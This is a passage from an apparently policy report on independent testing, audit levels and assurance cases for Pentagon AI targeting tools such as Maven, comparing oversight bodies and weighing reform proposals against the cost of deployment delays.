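| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

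In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 immediately achievable. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also wanted governments to include audits in procurement, with especially strong requirements for defence.

The levels measure how much an auditor has to take on trust, so even a level 4 audit could conclude that a product is terrible. Level 2 seems a sensible minimum for a tool that proposes targets, because a level 1 auditor accepts most of the organisation's statements. A level 2 team would repeat a sample of the Army's tests, interview analysts and confirm that the tested model is the one in use. GAO's October review of Pentagon AI projects covered management practices that a level 1 audit would barely examine, but did not test the tools.

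Auditors also need a rule for missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues want them to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds material without a good reason. If the Army refused to release the launcher tool's logs, for example, the auditor would report that nobody had shown the tool to be accurate in use.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a document that gives an auditor something specific to check. It has three parts: a claim about what the system does, evidence for the claim, and an argument that the evidence applies to real use. A short case for the launcher tool might read as follows:

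- Claim: When analysts have at least two minutes per box and use version 4 by day on this district's roads, fewer than 5 per cent of the targets they pass on are not launchers.
- Evidence: In a trial, analysts passed on 400 targets, of which 10 were lorries. That is 2.5 per cent, and even allowing for luck the true share is probably below 5 per cent.
- Argument: The trial used the camera and version now in service, video from randomly chosen days on these roads, and ordinary analysts with two minutes per box.

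If a commander then demands a decision every 20 seconds, the trial result is still accurate, but it no longer supports the way the unit uses the tool. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part of assurance cases for AI agents. Testers can follow every required procedure and still have little basis for predicting how an agent will behave in service.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says that a good claim should include the model version, the tasks, the operating conditions, who has authority over the system and how much risk is acceptable. The case should also state which changes call for new evidence. The paper warns against combining results that share a weakness. If the vendor and the Army both tested the launcher tool on pictures from the same archive, a second good score would add little evidence to the first.

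Staff of the Pentagon AI office, working with the research organisations MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, have already proposed assurance cases for the department. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone identifies an unexpected risk. It argues that a single case would reveal faults that specialists working separately miss. For example, a security team might check a robot's software and a safety board its machinery, without either testing whether an altered image could make the robot move dangerously.

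The framework doesn't specify who should review the case, and it lets developers set the procedure for accepting it. Maven's programme office could therefore write, review and approve its own case. Whether the department has adopted the framework is unconfirmed.

### How existing bodies measure up

The first table scores three bodies inside the Pentagon that test AI or help to assure it.

| Requirement | Pentagon testing office | Army test command | AI office's responsible-AI staff |
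|---|---|---|---|
| Separate appointment and budget | Partly: the Senate confirms the director and the budget has its own line, but the defence secretary cut the staff | No: it belongs to the Army, which buys the tool | No: they work for the office that runs Maven |
| Protected tenure | Partly: the president can dismiss the director but must give Congress reasons | No: Army leaders can reassign its commander | No known protection |
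| Access | Partly: the director can see all department records, but not everything a vendor holds | Partly: it works with soldiers and the tool, but contracts may limit vendor data | Unconfirmed |
| Competence | Partly: it knows combat testing but lost its emerging-technology directorate | Partly: it knows the mission, but its AI skills are unconfirmed | Partly: they specialise in AI, but had filled 3 of 10 posts by February 2026 |
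| Retest after every change | No: the law ties its main powers to production, not software updates | No known right | No known right |
| Delay or written reply | Partly: it can hold up full production of major weapons, but not first use | No: Army leaders can accept the faults and field the tool | No: they have no veto |
| Outside reporting | Yes: Congress receives its reports | Partly: the Army must send its results to the testing office | No: they report through the office that runs Maven |

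The second covers three bodies that review the work of others.

| Requirement | Pentagon inspector general | GAO | Dutch review committee (CTIVD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate appointment and budget | Partly: the Senate confirms the appointment, but the office is inside the department | Yes: it belongs to Congress | Partly: parliament nominates candidates, but control of the budget is unconfirmed |
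| Protected tenure | Partly: the law requires notice and reasons, but the president ignored it in 2025 | Yes: its head serves 15 years and the president cannot dismiss him | Unconfirmed |
| Access | Partly: the secretary can stop an audit to protect operations | Partly: its rights are weak in intelligence agencies | Yes: it can enter the two services' systems directly |
| Competence | Partly: its published AI audits cover management and security | Partly: it has technical staff, but its recent AI review did not test tools | Partly: it has IT specialists, but mainly checks legality |
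| Retest after every change | No: it can audit again, but not at the pace of updates | No: it reviews selected projects occasionally | Partly: it can look again, but no known rule covers each update |
| Delay or written reply | Partly: it can press for answers but cannot stop use | Partly: it gets replies, but the department can reject its advice | Yes: it can stop certain operations |
| Outside reporting | Yes: it reports to Congress | Yes: it reports to Congress | Yes: it has published reviews |

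The Pentagon's testing office has the best legal basis for evaluating a targeting tool. Section 139 of the U.S. Code lets its director send observers to tests and take concerns to the secretary without anyone's approval. A newer version of the Code also gives him access to the services' approved test plans. When he reports on a major programme, Congress must receive the same text as the secretary. He must also give Congress an unclassified version of any secret annual report, but section 139 doesn't require him to put that version online.

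The testing office's power to delay a system is tied to production, so it suits software poorly. It also leaves a gap when the department decides to use a major system before full production, because the director then only has to report as soon as practicable after that decision. The problem dates back to at least 1994, when GAO's *Low-Rate Initial Production Used to Buy Weapon Systems Prematurely* examined how the department bought weapons before full production.

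However, the director can designate a programme as major for the purposes of section 139. He could use this power to require his written approval of Maven's operational test plan, although officials might dispute whether the law's phrase "weapons, equipment, or munitions" covers a software platform. Whether he has designated Maven is unconfirmed.

Independent assurance requires people who are independent and also have power over the systems. In Britain, senior AI officers had that power but were not independent, while the outsiders on the ethics panel were independent but had no such power.

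### Proposals for reform

Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund testing centres at universities and research centres. The testing centres would compare tools with human analysts on classified data, attack each new model version, and measure how carefully operators check recommendations at the speed of real operations. Some of this work would take place outside the Pentagon, and the centres would have to report their results. They would be competent to do the work, but their independence would depend on their funding, which Congress could secure by funding them directly for several years.

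The cost need not be large by Pentagon standards. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 2 audit would cost $1 million, so 20 audits a year would cost $20 million, or 4 per cent of the $500 million limit on the Pentagon's agreement with Scale AI. Clearances and secure rooms would add to the cost, perhaps considerably.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a cheaper arrangement that is closer to the buyers. Companies would have to put their models through benchmarks before the Pentagon awards a contract, and a central store of results would let buyers compare versions over time. A unit inside the Pentagon's AI office would do the red-teaming. This arrangement could stop the department from buying a poor product, but the unit's leaders would also be responsible for Maven, so the unit would not meet the test of separate appointment.

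Congress could go further and create an evaluator by statute outside the department. Its head could have a long fixed term, like the head of GAO, and the evaluator could have the same right to records as the testing office. A body inside Congress would be harder for the president to control, but letting it halt the use of a tool would raise constitutional objections, because commanding the armed forces is the executive's job. It could more easily require the secretary to reply in writing. Raji and colleagues suggest another model, an oversight board that sets rules for auditors and disciplines those who break them, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for American financial auditors.

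A smaller change would be to amend section 4171 to apply when a software tool enters operational use or exceeds a set number of users. The testing office would then have to report before wide deployment. The office would need more AI specialists, and the law would need an emergency exception.

Kane and Chaudhry also want to separate security approval from accuracy testing. A model would quickly get provisional security approval, and staff would then monitor it continuously. Accuracy testing would remain a requirement that officials could not relax. They argue that a model never compared with analysts "has no business in a targeting cell". In a mid-2026 survey they cite, no Pentagon decision-maker reported a security approval in under six months, which conflicts with the claims of newer AI companies. If security approval fell from 12 months to three, a two-month accuracy trial could follow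 it and the tool would still reach troops seven months sooner.

None of these evaluators could do much without suitable contracts. For the launcher tool, the contract should let the government run its own tests, keep the logs, receive notice of every change and share results with an outside evaluator. It should also specify who settles disputes over access, so that a vendor can't use them to delay an audit. Section 4171 already bars a contractor that helped to develop a system from helping to set the criteria for judging it in operational tests. Congress could extend that rule to every AI tool used in targeting, including those outside major programmes.

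### The dispute over speed and testing

There are good reasons not to give an evaluator the last word in the middle of a battle. Commanders already answer for what their forces do, and can lose their posts for striking the wrong building. An evaluator who blocks a useful tool may never answer for the soldiers who died without it. If the two share the decision, each can blame the other.

They are weaker reasons to do without an evaluator. A commander can't weigh a fault that nobody has measured, and no accuracy figure for Maven in the Iran war is public. If he has to accept a known fault in writing, the decision is still his and it is clear who made it. It is also unclear how well accountability works after the event, since the Pentagon has published no findings on the Minab strike.

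Delaying deployment for a test can lead to deaths, however well the test is run. Suppose the launcher tool saves, on balance, one life every ten days by finding launchers before they fire. A 30-day delay for testing then leads to three more deaths. Suppose also that the test has a 20 per cent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill one person every 20 days. If nobody would have noticed the fault for 360 days, finding it saves 18 lives, so the test saves 3.6 lives on average, slightly more than the three lost to the delay. If users would have noticed it after 90 days, the test saves only 0.9 lives on average, fewer than the delay loses.

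In general, a test is worth the delay when

p × h × L > b × t

where p is the chance that the test finds a serious fault, h is the number of lives the fault costs per day, L is the number of days it would otherwise go unnoticed, b is the number of lives the tool saves per day, and t is the delay in days. No public estimate of these quantities is known for Maven. Much of the dispute therefore comes down to guesses about L, which good combat logs would make both shorter and easier to measure. Commanders who want to field tools quickly have a strong reason to keep such logs. They can also reduce the cost of waiting by giving the tool to one unit, with extra checks, while testing continues.

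Quick delivery brings little benefit if soldiers don't use the tool well. The Federation of American Scientists describes a DARPA programme in which test pilots could override an AI flying an aircraft, and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Kane and Chaudhry's argument that testing speeds up adoption is plausible, but the pilots' behaviour doesn't prove that a good test score would have made them trust the AI.

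Outsiders can also misjudge a mission. An evaluator might reject the launcher tool because two-thirds of its boxes are wrong, even though the unit uses them only to decide where to point a better camera. The Defense Science Board's warning about isolated red teams applies here, but the supplier audits suggest the opposite danger, that familiar inspectors become lenient. The work could be divided so that users state in advance how many errors they can accept and outsiders count the errors. Users who later changed the limit would have to explain why in writing.

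The services already test their equipment, and another layer of review could repeat their work. Kapusta and colleagues, who support more rigorous assurance, complain that developers have to rerun tests and write slightly different reports for parallel offices. An Army corps also produced the best-known accuracy figure for Maven, which was unflattering, and this suggests that the services can report poor results about systems they use.

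No newer result is public, and nothing obliged the corps to repeat its test when the models changed. An outside evaluator could accept the services' evidence in most cases and rerun one test in ten, chosen at random, on pictures the services had not seen. If its results matched the services' for several years, Congress would have a good reason to reduce the outside testing.
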